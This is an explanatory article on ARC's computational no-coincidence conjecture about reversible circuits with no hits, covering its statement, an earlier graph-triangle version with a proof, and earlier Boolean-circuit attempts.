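# The reversible-circuit version of the computational no-coincidence conjecture

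## The conjecture and the terms it uses

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an unproved statement in theoretical computer science about circuits with a very unlikely property. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, proposed it as a formal version of an idea that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had expressed only in words.

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), Gowers bases much of his answer to the title question on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

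A number is normal if every block of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence, so each digit appears a tenth of the time, each pair a hundredth of the time, and so on. Mathematicians widely believe that π is normal, but they are nowhere near a proof. They cannot even rule out that every digit of π is a 0 or a 1 from some point onwards. Gowers cites the 62.8 trillion digits computed by the time he wrote, which show no sign of a pattern, but his case for normality also depends on whether there could be a reason for a bias. He argues that π could not fail to be normal without such a reason, and that almost all the reasons he can imagine would have produced a visible bias within the first million digits.

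The reason Gowers has in mind can be any kind of argument, rigorous or not. Eric Neyman gives an example in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the post in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made the conjecture public. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, he would expect there to be an explanation that someone could give him, even if nobody could turn it into a proof. Gowers also suggests a sharper version of the principle, in which explanations tend to be easier to find for greater coincidences. ARC's conjecture limits how long the explanation can be, but not how hard it is to find.

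Nobody can prove or refute the principle as it stands, because neither "outrageous coincidence" nor "reason" has a definition. ARC picked a narrow setting in which both terms have precise substitutes. The coincidence is a property of a circuit, and the reason is a short string of bits that a fixed algorithm can check.

### Circuits that permute bit strings

A bit is a 0 or a 1. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of wires, which each carry one bit, and gates, which each read the bits on a few wires and output new ones. The usual gates are AND, OR and NOT, and a circuit's size is the number of gates it has. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from the inputs 00, 01 or 10.

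A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs, and different inputs always give different outputs, so the output determines the input. Such a one-to-one matching is called a bijection. The standard example on three bits is the Toffoli gate, which flips the third bit when the first two are both 1 and otherwise changes nothing.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 |
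| 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 |
| 110 | 111 |
| 111 | 110 |

Every three-bit string appears exactly once in the right-hand column. Each ordering of the eight strings gives a different reversible gate, so there are 8! = 40,320 reversible gates on three bits.

Every gate in a reversible circuit has an inverse, so running the inverses in reverse order inverts the whole circuit (*Two combinatorial MA-complete problems*, 2020). A reversible circuit on m wires is therefore a permutation of the 2ᵐ bit strings of length m, meaning that it never sends two different strings to the same string. Restricting circuits to reversible gates takes away little computing power, because a designer with some spare wires that start at 0 can convert an ordinary Boolean circuit into a reversible one, and the number of gates grows by at most a constant factor.

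### The property, and the smallest case

ARC's circuits have 3n wires, where n can be any positive whole number. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, since the other 2n bits can take any values.

When n = 1, there are three wires, and four inputs end in 0. The table gives the outputs of two circuits on these inputs. One circuit is a single NOT gate on the third wire, and the other is a single Toffoli gate.

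| Input ending in 0 | Output, NOT on third wire | Output, Toffoli gate |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 001 | 000 (hit) |
| 010 | 011 | 010 (hit) |
| 100 | 101 | 100 (hit) |
| 110 | 111 | 111 |

The NOT circuit has property P because all four outputs end in 1. The Toffoli circuit lacks it because three of its four outputs end in 0, and even one such output would be enough to violate P.

Of the 40,320 permutations of the three-bit strings, 576, or one in 70, have property P. The four inputs ending in 0 must map to the four strings ending in 1, which they can do in 4! = 24 ways, and the other four inputs can map to the remaining four strings in 24 ways, giving 24 × 24 = 576. The fraction falls extremely fast as n grows, which is why ARC can treat property P as its outrageous coincidence.

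### Certificates, NP and coNP

Running a circuit on 2²ⁿ inputs is enough to determine whether it has property P. That is four inputs for a circuit with three wires (n = 1), but about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ when n = 100.

Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is at most some fixed polynomial in the size of the input. Long multiplication qualifies, since it takes roughly d² simple steps for two numbers of d digits. Running a circuit on one input also qualifies. Running a circuit of moderate size on all 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros takes too many steps to qualify.

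A certificate for the answer to a yes-or-no question is a string that lets an efficient algorithm check the answer, even if finding the answer is hard. Its length must be at most polynomial in the size of the question. NP is the class of questions whose yes answers have certificates, and coNP is the class of questions whose no answers have them. Gowers gives an example that belongs to both, the question of whether a large number N has a factor, other than 1, that is smaller than k. If it does, the factor is a certificate, because a checker can divide N by it. If it does not, the complete list of N's prime factors is a certificate. The checker multiplies them together, confirms with a known polynomial-time test that each is prime, and sees that none is below k. Few natural questions in NP are known to have certificates for both answers.

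Deciding whether a circuit has property P is in coNP. If the circuit lacks P, any hit is a certificate, which can be checked by running the circuit on it and looking at the last n bits of the output. If the circuit has P, nobody knows a kind of certificate that works in every case. The obvious candidate is a list of 2²ⁿ outputs, which is far too long to serve as a certificate.

### The statement

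The conjecture supplies a weaker kind of evidence for the yes answers. In full, it reads as follows.

There exists a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes as input a reversible circuit C on 3n wires and an advice string, such that:

- for every C that has property P, there exists an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, with which V accepts C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such advice string exists.

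The algorithm V is the verifier. The requirement on circuits with property P is called completeness, and the requirement on random circuits is called soundness. ARC suggests generating a random circuit from n² layers of n randomly chosen three-bit gates, though it expects the details to matter little as long as the circuits are deep enough.

The order of the quantifiers does a lot of work. One verifier has to serve for all circuits of all sizes. If V could vary with the circuit, the statement would be empty: for a circuit with property P one would pick an algorithm that accepts everything, and for any other circuit an algorithm that rejects everything. The advice string, by contrast, may be different for each circuit. (Complexity theorists often use "advice" for a string that depends only on the length of the input. ARC's advice strings depend on the circuit itself and play the part of certificates.)

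Completeness requires only that a suitable string exist, not that anyone can find it efficiently or understand it. ARC suspects that the string can be short, with a length proportional to the size of the circuit up to logarithmic factors. Soundness applies to every possible string, including strings designed to mislead, so V can be used with strings from an untrusted source.

An easy case is a large circuit whose last wire passes through one NOT gate and nothing else. Every input that ends in 0 gives an output that ends in 1, so the circuit has no hits. V could confirm this from the circuit diagram with an empty advice string. The advice matters for circuits whose structure is hard to find but easy to check once pointed out.

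V must accept every circuit with property P when given the right advice, but it may also accept some circuits that lack the property. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) describes this as room for false positives, because far fewer than 1% of random circuits have property P and V can wrongly accept others while staying within its allowance. A checker of mathematical proofs, by contrast, must never accept a false theorem. For this reason ARC compares the advice to a heuristic argument, which gives a reason to expect a statement to be true but falls short of proof. Advice that V accepts shows that the circuit has some feature that might well leave it without hits, but it need not show that there are none.

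The 99% figure must refer to large n. With n = 1, ARC's recipe produces a single three-bit gate, drawn uniformly from the 40,320 possible gates, and one in 70 of these has property P. Completeness requires V to accept every gate with the property, which is about 1.4% of random circuits, so V cannot reject 99% of them. This doesn't affect the substance of the conjecture, which is about what happens as circuits grow.

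### The same statement in terms of NP

In short, the conjecture is that some set in NP contains every reversible circuit with property P but at most 1% of random reversible circuits.

The two forms are equivalent. Suppose a verifier V of the required kind exists, and let S be the set of circuits that V accepts with at least one advice string of the permitted length. Such a string certifies that the circuit belongs to S, so S is in NP. By completeness, S contains every circuit with property P, and by soundness, it excludes 99% of random circuits. Conversely, suppose a set S with these features exists. Because S is in NP, an efficient algorithm can check certificates of membership. That algorithm can serve as V, with the certificates as advice.

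The set of all reversible circuits is in NP but is far too large. The set of circuits with property P is small enough, but it is in NP only if NP = coNP. The conjecture is that there is a set between these two that is somewhat larger than the set of circuits with property P and whose members all have certificates.

In this form the conjecture no longer mentions "structure" or "explanation", and the certificates for S might not naturally read as descriptions of how a circuit works. ARC acknowledges in a footnote that the formal claim is technically weaker than the one it cares about. A proof of the conjecture would therefore not automatically provide explanations. A disproof would be more informative, because it would show that every choice of V either fails to accept some circuit with property P, whatever advice it is given, or accepts too many random circuits.

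### Where the conjecture came from

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, and Neyman published it in February 2025, when ARC had not worked on it directly for a while. He describes it as ARC's best attempt to capture Gowers's principle in a restricted setting, but says ARC is not committed to this formulation. For example, if somebody found a verifier that met both requirements just by running the circuit on cleverly chosen inputs, ARC would want to revise the wording. Neyman says the conjecture could be false for a reason unrelated to explanations, but he thinks it is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason.

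ARC is interested in the conjecture because it hopes to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks from their internal structure. It is confident that such explanations exist because it believes that surprising mathematical structure always has a reason. A formal statement lets others test that belief, and ARC writes that a refutation might lead it to change its research direction.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed direction for other reasons. According to its *Competing with sampling*, ARC re-oriented its work in 2025 around the more concrete goal of understanding the outputs of neural networks better than one can by running them on random inputs. The no-coincidence principle remains part of the agenda, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, counts it among the oldest parts. ARC still expects that when one of its estimates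 is badly wrong, there will be a structural reason, which somebody could supply to the estimator as advice. The same researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

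## An earlier version about graphs with too many triangles

Before ARC settled on circuits, it tried applying the no-coincidence principle to graphs. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, described this attempt in a comment under Neyman's post. The graph version turned out to be true, but for what he calls a relatively uninteresting reason. He still recommends it as an exercise because it has the same parts as the later conjecture and the proof is short.

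### The random graphs

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. Three vertices form a triangle if each pair is joined by an edge. ARC's graphs have three groups of n vertices, and edges run only between different groups, so every triangle has one vertex in each group. There are n² possible edges between any two groups and 3n² in total. A random graph contains each possible edge independently with probability p, which ARC took to be 1/√n up to a constant factor. The calculations below use exactly 1/√n, since a different constant would change the numbers but not the powers of n.

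A typical graph then has about 3n^1.5 edges, many more than its number of vertices but far fewer than the 3n² possible edges. An edge is in one triangle on average, because there are n candidates for the third vertex and each has edges to both ends with probability p² = 1/n. In much sparser graphs most edges are in no triangle, and Alvarado, Gonçalves de Oliveira and Griffiths (2023), in *Moderate deviations of triangle counts in sparse Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, expect large deviations to behave differently there. ARC's density is on the boundary between these sparser graphs and denser ones.

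There are n³ ways to choose one vertex from each group, and the three edges are all present with probability p³ = n^(-1.5), so the mean number of triangles is n^1.5.

The variance is a sum over pairs of possible triangles. Each pair contributes its covariance, which is the probability that both triangles are present minus what that probability would be if they were independent.

- A triangle paired with itself contributes about p³. There are n³ such pairs, which add up to n^1.5.
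- Two different triangles with a common edge have five edges between them, so both are present with probability p⁵, while independence would give p⁶. There are about 3n⁴ such pairs, and they add up to about 3n⁴p⁵ = 3n^1.5.
- Two triangles without a common edge are independent, even if they have a vertex in common, and contribute nothing.

The variance is therefore about 4n^1.5, and the standard deviation is about 2n^0.75.

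| Quantity | Formula | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible edges | 3n² | 300,000,000 |
| Expected edges | 3n^1.5 | 3,000,000 |
| Mean number of triangles | n^1.5 | 1,000,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 2n^0.75 | 2,000 |
| Mean number of triangles at one vertex | √n | 100 |

### When the number of triangles is outrageous

Hilton counts a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it has at least on the order of n^(1.75+ε) triangles, where ε is any fixed positive number. The number of triangles in such a graph is about n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the mean.

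If the number of triangles followed a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding the mean by s standard deviations would be at most e^(-s²/2). With s of order n^(1+ε), the exponent is of order n^(2+2ε). There are only 2^(3n²) possible graphs. Even if each were a separate random draw, the expected number with so many triangles would tend to zero, because n^(2+2ε) eventually exceeds any multiple of n². Without the ε, both exponents would be of order n², and which was larger would depend on the constants.

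This is a much stricter test than asking whether one random graph is likely to have so many triangles. Hilton explains the reason with a smaller example. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 statements. If each statement has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and there is no need to look for a reason behind each one. ARC wants the principle to apply only where this kind of selection cannot explain the outcome, and it chose property P for circuits by the same standard.

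Graphs with that many triangles do exist. The graph with every possible edge has n³. The normal distribution is only a naive estimate, and it is badly wrong this far from the mean because there are likelier ways for a graph to get extra triangles than by luck spread over all its edges. Alvarado and colleagues worked out the likeliest ways for ordinary random graphs, which have a single group of vertices, at densities slightly above ARC's. Small excesses need no structural cause. Larger ones most likely come from a star (one vertex with unusually many neighbours), a hub (several vertices each joined to a sizeable share of the graph) or a clique (a set of vertices with every possible edge between them).

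The same reasoning applies to three groups. Suppose n = 10,000 and every possible edge is present among 210 vertices from each group. These 132,300 edges form about 9.3 million triangles, and the chance that they are all present is one in 10^264,600. The normal distribution would put the chance of reaching 10 million triangles far lower, at roughly one in 10^4,400,000.

### The proposition and a proof

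The no-coincidence principle for triangles is the following proposition. For every ε > 0 there is a linear-time verifier V, which takes as input a graph, written as a list of its edges, and an advice string, such that:

- for every graph with at least on the order of n^(1.75+ε) triangles, if n is large enough, there is an advice string of length linear in the number of edges with which V accepts;
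- for a random graph, the probability that any advice string makes V accept tends to zero as n grows.

Linear time means that the number of steps is at most a constant times the length of the input. In the circuit conjecture V may take polynomial time, but here that would make the result trivial, because V could ignore the advice and count the triangles by checking all n³ triples of vertices. Checking only the pairs of neighbours of each vertex is faster, but on a typical graph it still takes on the order of n² steps, while the list has only about 3n^1.5 edges.

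The input format also matters. If V received a table with an entry for each of the 3n² possible edges, reading it would take on the order of n² steps. In about the same time, up to logarithmic factors, V could count the triangles in any graph whose vertices all have a normal number of neighbours. It could accept all other graphs without counting, since a random graph is very unlikely to be one of them. V would then have almost no need for the advice.

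Given the list of edges, the proof uses the pigeonhole principle. Every triangle has exactly one vertex in the first group, which has n vertices, so if there are n^(1.75+ε) triangles, some vertex in that group lies in at least n^(0.75+ε) of them. In a random graph, a vertex lies in only about √n triangles, because it has about √n neighbours in each of the other two groups, and each of the roughly n pairs of these neighbours is joined by an edge with probability 1/√n. The advice therefore consists of a vertex v that lies in too many triangles and a list of those triangles.

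The list is short enough. Each triangle at v has a different edge opposite v, so there cannot be more triangles at v than edges in the graph.

Checking it takes linear time. V reads through the edges once and marks the neighbours of v. The advice gives the triangles in the order in which their opposite edges appear in the input, so V can go through the two lists side by side. It confirms that each opposite edge is really in the graph and that both of its ends have a mark. V accepts if it counts at least n^0.75 triangles. (The name of v would in fact be enough advice, because V could find the triangles itself by going through the edges a second time and counting those with marks at both ends.)

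No advice can make V count a triangle that is not there, so V accepts only if some vertex lies in n^0.75 triangles. In a random graph, the chance that a given vertex has more than 2√n neighbours in either of the other groups is exponentially small in √n. Otherwise, at most 4n pairs of its neighbours, one from each group, could form a triangle with it. At most 4√n of these pairs are expected to have an edge, and the chance that more than 8√n do is again exponentially small in √n. There are only 3n vertices, so the chance that any of them lies in more than 8√n triangles tends to zero. Once n is above 4,096, n^0.75 is larger than 8√n, so the chance that any advice makes V accept a random graph also tends to zero, as soundness requires.

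V would still reject almost all random graphs if its threshold were 8√n instead of n^0.75. It would then accept every graph with more than 8n^1.5 triangles, which is only eight times the mean and, for large n, nowhere near outrageous. The proof therefore doesn't rely on the coincidence being extreme. V also doesn't determine whether a hub or a clique produced the triangles, because the advice only shows where there are too many.

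### Polygons and permanents

According to Hilton, Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result in two directions. One was to polygons with k sides. The graph has k groups of n vertices arranged in a ring, with edges only between neighbouring groups, so there are kn² possible edges. Each polygon has one vertex from each group and goes once around the ring.

Hilton's hint for this case is to write the number of polygons as the trace of a matrix product, tr(A₁A₂…Aₖ). The matrix A₁ has a row for each vertex in the first group and a column for each vertex in the second, with a 1 where there is an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The other matrices do the same for the later pairs of groups, ending with Aₖ, which pairs the last group with the first. Each entry of A₁A₂ is the number of two-step paths from a vertex in the first group to a vertex in the third. In the full product, the diagonal entry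 for a vertex v is the number of paths around the ring from v back to v. The trace is the sum of these entries, so it counts every polygon once.

For any fixed k, one way to use the formula is to let the advice name a vertex v with a large diagonal entry. V writes a 1 at v and a 0 at the other vertices in v's group. It then gives each vertex in the next group the sum of the numbers at its neighbours in the previous group, and continues until it is back at v. This computes the entry in linear time because it uses each edge once. With p = 1/√n, a polygon count that is n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the mean is about n^(0.25+ε) times the mean, whatever k is. By the pigeonhole principle, some vertex is then in at least that many times its expected number of polygons, as with triangles.

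The other extension was to permanents. The permanent of a square matrix is a sum with one term for each way of choosing one entry from every row and every column, and each term is the product of the chosen entries. The determinant has the same terms, but half of them have a minus sign. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Vaintrob's introduction to the subject, *Permanents much more than you wanted to know*, explains that if the entries are 0s and 1s that record the edges of a directed graph, the permanent is the number of ways to cover all the graph's vertices with cycles that share no vertices.

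Permanents look like a more promising test because they are hard to compute. Determinants take polynomial time, but Leslie Valiant proved that computing permanents is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as any of them. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such a problem, so a verifier could not simply calculate the permanent the way it could count triangles.

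Even so, ARC concluded that neither polygons nor permanents were rich enough to give an interesting no-coincidence principle. The difficulty of computing permanents exactly may be less relevant than it seems. *Permanents much more than you wanted to know* points out that randomised algorithms can closely approximate the permanent of a matrix with no negative entries. For such matrices, an enormous excess would be easy to detect even though the exact value is hard to compute.

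### Too many and too few

You can show that a graph has many triangles by listing them, so one would expect a claim of excess triangles to be in NP. Property P is a coNP claim that something is absent, and no short list of examples can establish it. The advice for a circuit therefore has to describe a feature of the circuit that would explain the absence.

Random graphs show a similar asymmetry. A graph with far too many triangles typically looks like an ordinary random graph with a clique or a hub on a vanishing fraction of its vertices, as Huang and Li (2026) explain in *The lower tail of triangle counts in sparse random graphs*. They show that having too few triangles changes the whole graph, at edge densities that tend to zero but stay well above n^(-0.5). For example, if the number of triangles is at most half the mean, the graph typically looks like a random graph with about 79% of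 the usual edges everywhere. This uniform thinning is typical down to about 0.92% of the mean number of triangles. Below that point, the vertices split into two equal halves with most edges running between them. Just below it, edges within a half have about 1.7% of their usual density and edges between the halves about 85%.

Neither case has a small set of vertices that one could point to. Alvarado and colleagues remark that for too few triangles it is "more difficult to talk about 'causes'". Advice could still describe a split into halves, with one bit per vertex, and V could check the split by counting the edges inside each half. But Huang and Li's result is about typical graphs with few triangles, and completeness would require advice for every such graph, including any that have few triangles for some other reason.

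ARC's triangle setting could not have tested this, because at its density a shortage of triangles is never outrageous. A graph with no triangles is only about n^0.75/2 standard deviations below the mean, which is 500 when n = 10,000. Under the normal distribution, this has probability about e^(-n^1.5/8), so among 2^(3n²) graphs we would expect a great many to have no triangles by chance. To pose the harder question, ARC needed objects for which an absence would be an outrageous coincidence, and for which V could not just count.

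## Earlier versions about ordinary Boolean circuits

The Alignment Research Center turned from graphs to Boolean circuits because many mathematical statements are equivalent to statements about circuits. Its example is the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A circuit can take five numbers k, p, q, a and b in binary and output 1 exactly when p + q = 2k and ab equals neither p nor q. The conjecture is true if and only if for every k > 1 there are p and q, both greater than 1, such that the circuit outputs 1 for all a and b greater than 1. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so the full conjecture needs a family of circuits, one for each size of k.

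The last part of that statement, that a circuit outputs 1 whatever a and b are, is nearly the simplest claim one can make about a circuit. ARC started with claims of this kind.

### Circuits that always output 1

The first version was about circuits with n input wires and one output wire. The coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on all 2ⁿ inputs. Otherwise the statement had the same form as the later conjecture.

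The property looks like an outrageous coincidence if random circuits behave like random functions. A random function's output on each input is an independent fair coin flip, so the function outputs 1 on every input with probability 2^(-2ⁿ). With ten input wires, that is about one in 10³⁰⁸.

However, V can meet both requirements just by running the circuit on seven fixed inputs and accepting if the output is 1 every time. A circuit that always outputs 1 passes, which gives completeness. A random function passes with probability 1/2⁷ = 1/128, or about 0.8%, which is within the 1% that soundness allows. A stricter threshold would only require more inputs. With 30 inputs, fewer than one random function in a billion would pass.

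This V also accepts a circuit that outputs 0 on a single input, unless that input is one of the seven. It doesn't use the advice or look at how the gates are connected, so the statement could be true even if no circuit had an explanation for always outputting 1. The triangle version had a similar weakness, because V could detect the excess by counting.

### Why deep random circuits become constant

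ARC's other objection was that random circuits often don't behave like random functions. Some of the most natural ways to generate them, such as stacking many layers of random gates, mostly produce circuits that output the same bit on every input.

*Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) enumerates a small case. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs and one output, because each of the four input pairs can give 0 or 1. Two random gates read the same two input wires, and a third random gate reads their outputs. Of the 16³ = 4,096 ways to choose the three gates, 680 (about 17%) give a circuit that always outputs 1, compared with 6% for a single random gate. The figures for deeper circuits of the same kind follow from Fink's exact counts.

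| Layers of gates | Always outputs 1 | Always outputs 0 or always outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| 3 | 24.9% | 49.8% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 62.3% |

The percentages cannot decrease from one layer to the next, because two inputs that produce the same values on every wire of some layer also produce the same values in every later layer.

The same thing happens in wider circuits. Suppose each layer has N wires, and each wire is the output of a gate that reads two randomly chosen wires from the previous layer and computes one of the 16 functions, chosen uniformly. Let d be the fraction of wires in a given layer that differ between runs on two different inputs.

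A gate in the next layer reads two wires that both agree with probability (1 − d)², in which case its output is the same in both runs. Otherwise, the two runs use different rows of the gate's truth table. These rows contain independent random bits, so the outputs differ with probability 1/2. The expected fraction of differing wires in the next layer is therefore

½ × (1 − (1 − d)²) = d − d²/2.

This is always smaller than d unless d is zero. The formula is a special case of one in *Boolean Dynamics with Random Couplings*, a review by Aldana, Coppersmith and Kadanoff of networks whose nodes are on or off and update in steps. Biologists have used these networks to model how genes regulate each other. In a network with fixed connections the formula is an approximation, because the same gates act at every step. It holds if the gates and connections are redrawn at each step, as in a layered circuit,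 where each layer has new gates.

Drossel's *Random Boolean Networks* (2007) sorts the 16 gates into classes, which helps explain the formula. Two gates are constant. Two others, XOR and its negation, change their output whenever one input changes. The remaining twelve respond to a change in one randomly chosen input half the time, if the other input is random. Averaged over all 16 gates, the probability that changing one input changes the output is one half. Each wire feeds two gates on average, so one differing wire produces an average of one differing wire in the next layer. Larger differences shrink because some gates read two differing wires, and such a gate is no more likely to give different outputs than a gate that reads one.

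In a very wide circuit the differences die out slowly, with d close to 2/t after t layers. If two inputs differ on half their bits, d is still about 0.019 after 100 layers. But the number of differing wires is a whole number that fluctuates randomly, and once it reaches zero it stays there. Reaching zero typically takes on the order of √N layers for a given pair of inputs. Each further stretch of that length merges a pair that still differs with at least some fixed probability. If there are n input bits and n wires per layer, then a constant times n^1.5 layers is enough to merge all 2ⁿ inputs with high probability.

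Such a circuit always gives the same output, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so about half of these circuits have the property. Completeness requires V to accept that half, but soundness allows it to accept only 1% of random circuits, so no V can satisfy both. If soundness applied only to circuits that lack the property, the task would be trivial again, because nearly all of those circuits always output 0 and V could reject them after one run.

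The problem also arises when gates aren't chosen uniformly at random. Machta, DeDeo and colleagues (2011), in *Parallel Complexity of Random Boolean Circuits*, studied layered circuits in which every gate is an AND or an OR. With two-input gates and more ANDs than ORs, a typical input soon leads to a layer with a 0 on every wire. They estimate that this takes about 30 layers in a circuit with 1,000 wires per layer and 40% OR gates. With equal numbers of ANDs and ORs, the wires still end up all 0 or all 1, but this takes about 1,400 layers if half the input bits are 1s. These circuits are not exactly constant, because an input of all 0s stays all 0s and one of all 1s stays all 1s. *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (2020) also suggests that AND and OR circuits compute a single Boolean function in the limit of large depth.

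### Gates with three inputs

If each gate reads three wires and computes one of the 256 functions of three bits, the same calculation gives ½ × (1 − (1 − d)³) for the next layer. When d is small, this is about 1.5d, so small differences grow on average instead of holding steady. The table gives the expected fraction across layers, in the limit of large width, for two inputs that initially differ on half their bits.

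| Layers | d, two-input gates | d, three-input gates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 0.305 | 0.411 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.387 |
| 10 | 0.129 | 0.382 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.382 |

With three-input gates, the fraction settles at (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38, and the circuit keeps some information about its input. Machta and colleagues found a similar change for AND and OR gates. If each gate has three inputs and between a third and two thirds of the gates are ORs, the wires don't all become equal until the number of layers is exponential in the width.

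At any finite width, though, two runs can agree by chance on every wire of a layer, and they are then identical in every later layer. Once the runs differ on 38% of the wires, the probability of this happening in any one layer is exponentially small in the width. If the width stays fixed and the depth keeps growing, it eventually happens to every pair of inputs.

Sufficiently deep random circuits almost always compute a constant function, even when each gate reads the whole previous layer. Fink solved this case exactly in *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine*. With k wires per layer, once the depth is well beyond 2ᵏ layers, the output is almost certainly the same for every input, and is 0 or 1 with roughly equal probability. This happens because each layer sends every k-bit string to an independent random k-bit string, so two different strings merge with probability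 2^(-k) per layer. With 100 wires, the circuit would need about 10³⁰ layers to become constant, far more than any circuit of reasonable size has. But a random gate that reads 100 wires needs a truth table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, so such gates are no use for building small circuits.

Three-input gates delay the collapse long enough for circuits of polynomial size, but they do not make the circuits behave like random functions. Two unrelated inputs give the same output bit about 62% of the time, instead of half. Inputs that differ in only one bit agree even more often. On average that bit affects 1.5 wires in the next layer, but it may affect none, and in a wide circuit the difference disappears for about 42% of such pairs. The final gate is constantly 1 with probability 1/256, so the circuit always outputs 1 with at least that probability, compared with 2^(-2ⁿ) for a random function.

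### Circuits that never output all zeros

ARC's next version dealt with the sampling problem. The circuits now had 2n input wires and n output wires, and the coincidence was that no input produces an output of n zeros. A random function gives all zeros on a particular input with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of such inputs among all 2²ⁿ is 2ⁿ. With n = 10, that is about a thousand inputs out of a million, and having none would be very surprising.

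V now learns almost nothing from running the circuit on a few inputs. If V tries m inputs, a random function outputs all zeros on at least one of them with probability at most m/2ⁿ. With n = 100 and a billion runs, this is less than one in 10²¹. A verifier that accepts unless it finds an all-zero output would accept nearly every random function, so soundness would fail. Advice about which inputs to try wouldn't help, because a random function also gives non-zero outputs on nearly all inputs.

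Completeness limits how V can use other patterns in the outputs. For any list of m inputs paired with non-zero outputs, there is a circuit that stores the list, gives the listed outputs on those inputs, and outputs all 1s on every other input. This circuit has the property, so V must accept it. If V bases its decision only on the m outputs, it must also accept a random function that gives the same outputs on those inputs.

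This argument doesn't rule out every verifier based on sampling. Storing the list takes more gates as m grows, and V can run a circuit more times than the circuit has gates. A small circuit cannot store arbitrary outputs for that many inputs.

Random circuits still collapse in this version, and the problem is worse. A deep circuit of random two-input gates sends every input to the same n-bit string. Each bit of that string is an independent fair coin flip, so the string is all zeros with probability 2^(-n). Almost every such circuit therefore has the property, compared with about half in the always-1 version.

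Shallow circuits have the same problem. A circuit can never output all zeros if one of its output wires is always 1. If each of the n final gates is a random three-input gate, the chance that at least one always outputs 1 is 1 − (255/256)ⁿ, or about 98% when n = 1,000. V would again have to accept nearly all random circuits.

Banning constant gates would reduce this problem but not remove it. With two-input gates, the ban raises the average number of wires that a single change affects from 1 to 8/7, according to the formula in Drossel, so some differences persist. But in a wide circuit, about three quarters of the pairs of inputs that differ in one bit would still give identical n-bit outputs, whereas a random function gives two inputs the same output with probability 2^(-n). A more careful choice of random circuits might avoid this, but it would have to stop gates from discarding so much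 information.

A better version of the conjecture therefore needed a property that V could not detect by sampling, and random circuits that resembled random functions closely enough for that property to be an outrageous coincidence. ARC kept the idea of an output that never occurs, which seemed hard to detect by sampling, and replaced ordinary circuits with reversible ones, which never map two inputs to the same output.

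## How closely random reversible circuits resemble random permutations

Deep random circuits of ordinary gates become constant because runs on two different inputs sometimes agree on every wire of a layer, after which they stay identical. This cannot happen in a reversible circuit, because each layer permutes the strings on its wires, so different inputs give different strings after every layer.

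Random reversible gates also spread differences better. Let d again be the fraction of wires that differ between two runs. The calculation for ordinary three-input gates needs only one change. If a gate's inputs differ between the runs, a uniformly random reversible gate sends them to two random different strings. Seven strings differ from any given one, and four of the seven differ from it in any particular bit, so each output wire differs with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2. The expected fraction in the next layer is

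4/7 × (1 − (1 − d)³).

This changes the value at which d settles from 0.38 to exactly 1/2, the value for two unrelated random strings. For a circuit with 300 wires and two inputs that differ in a single bit, the formula gives a d of about 0.496 after 15 layers.

How closely a reversible circuit resembles a random permutation depends on its gates, wiring and depth. Keeping inputs distinct is not enough, since even a circuit with no gates does that.

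### ARC's random circuit

ARC's random circuit on 3n wires has n² layers of n gates each. Each layer randomly divides the wires into groups of three and applies one gate to each group. Each gate is drawn independently and uniformly from the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits. With n = 100, the circuit has 300 wires and a million gates in 10,000 layers.

Such a circuit cannot be a uniformly random permutation, because there are too few circuits. With n = 100, there are fewer than 2^3,600 ways to wire a layer and choose its gates, so there are fewer than 2^(3.6 × 10⁷) circuits. There are more than 2^(10⁹²) permutations of the 300-bit strings. Random circuits can therefore resemble random permutations only in limited ways, such as their outputs on a moderate number of inputs.

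### Gate sets that leave a pattern

The choice of gates can make the conjecture trivial. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, a reader gave the example of circuits made only of Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate leaves a string of zeros unchanged, so every such circuit sends the all-zero input to the all-zero output, which is a hit. None of these circuits has property P, so a verifier that rejects everything would meet both requirements.

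With two-bit gates, the conjecture would be true for a different reason, which again has nothing to do with explanations. Each of the 24 reversible gates on two bits is affine, meaning that each output bit is the XOR of some of the input bits, possibly flipped. Any circuit of such gates is affine too, as Gay, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*. A hit is then a solution of n linear equations in 2n unknown bits, so V could check for one by Gaussian elimination, without advice. In a deep random circuit of this kind, a solution almost always exists.

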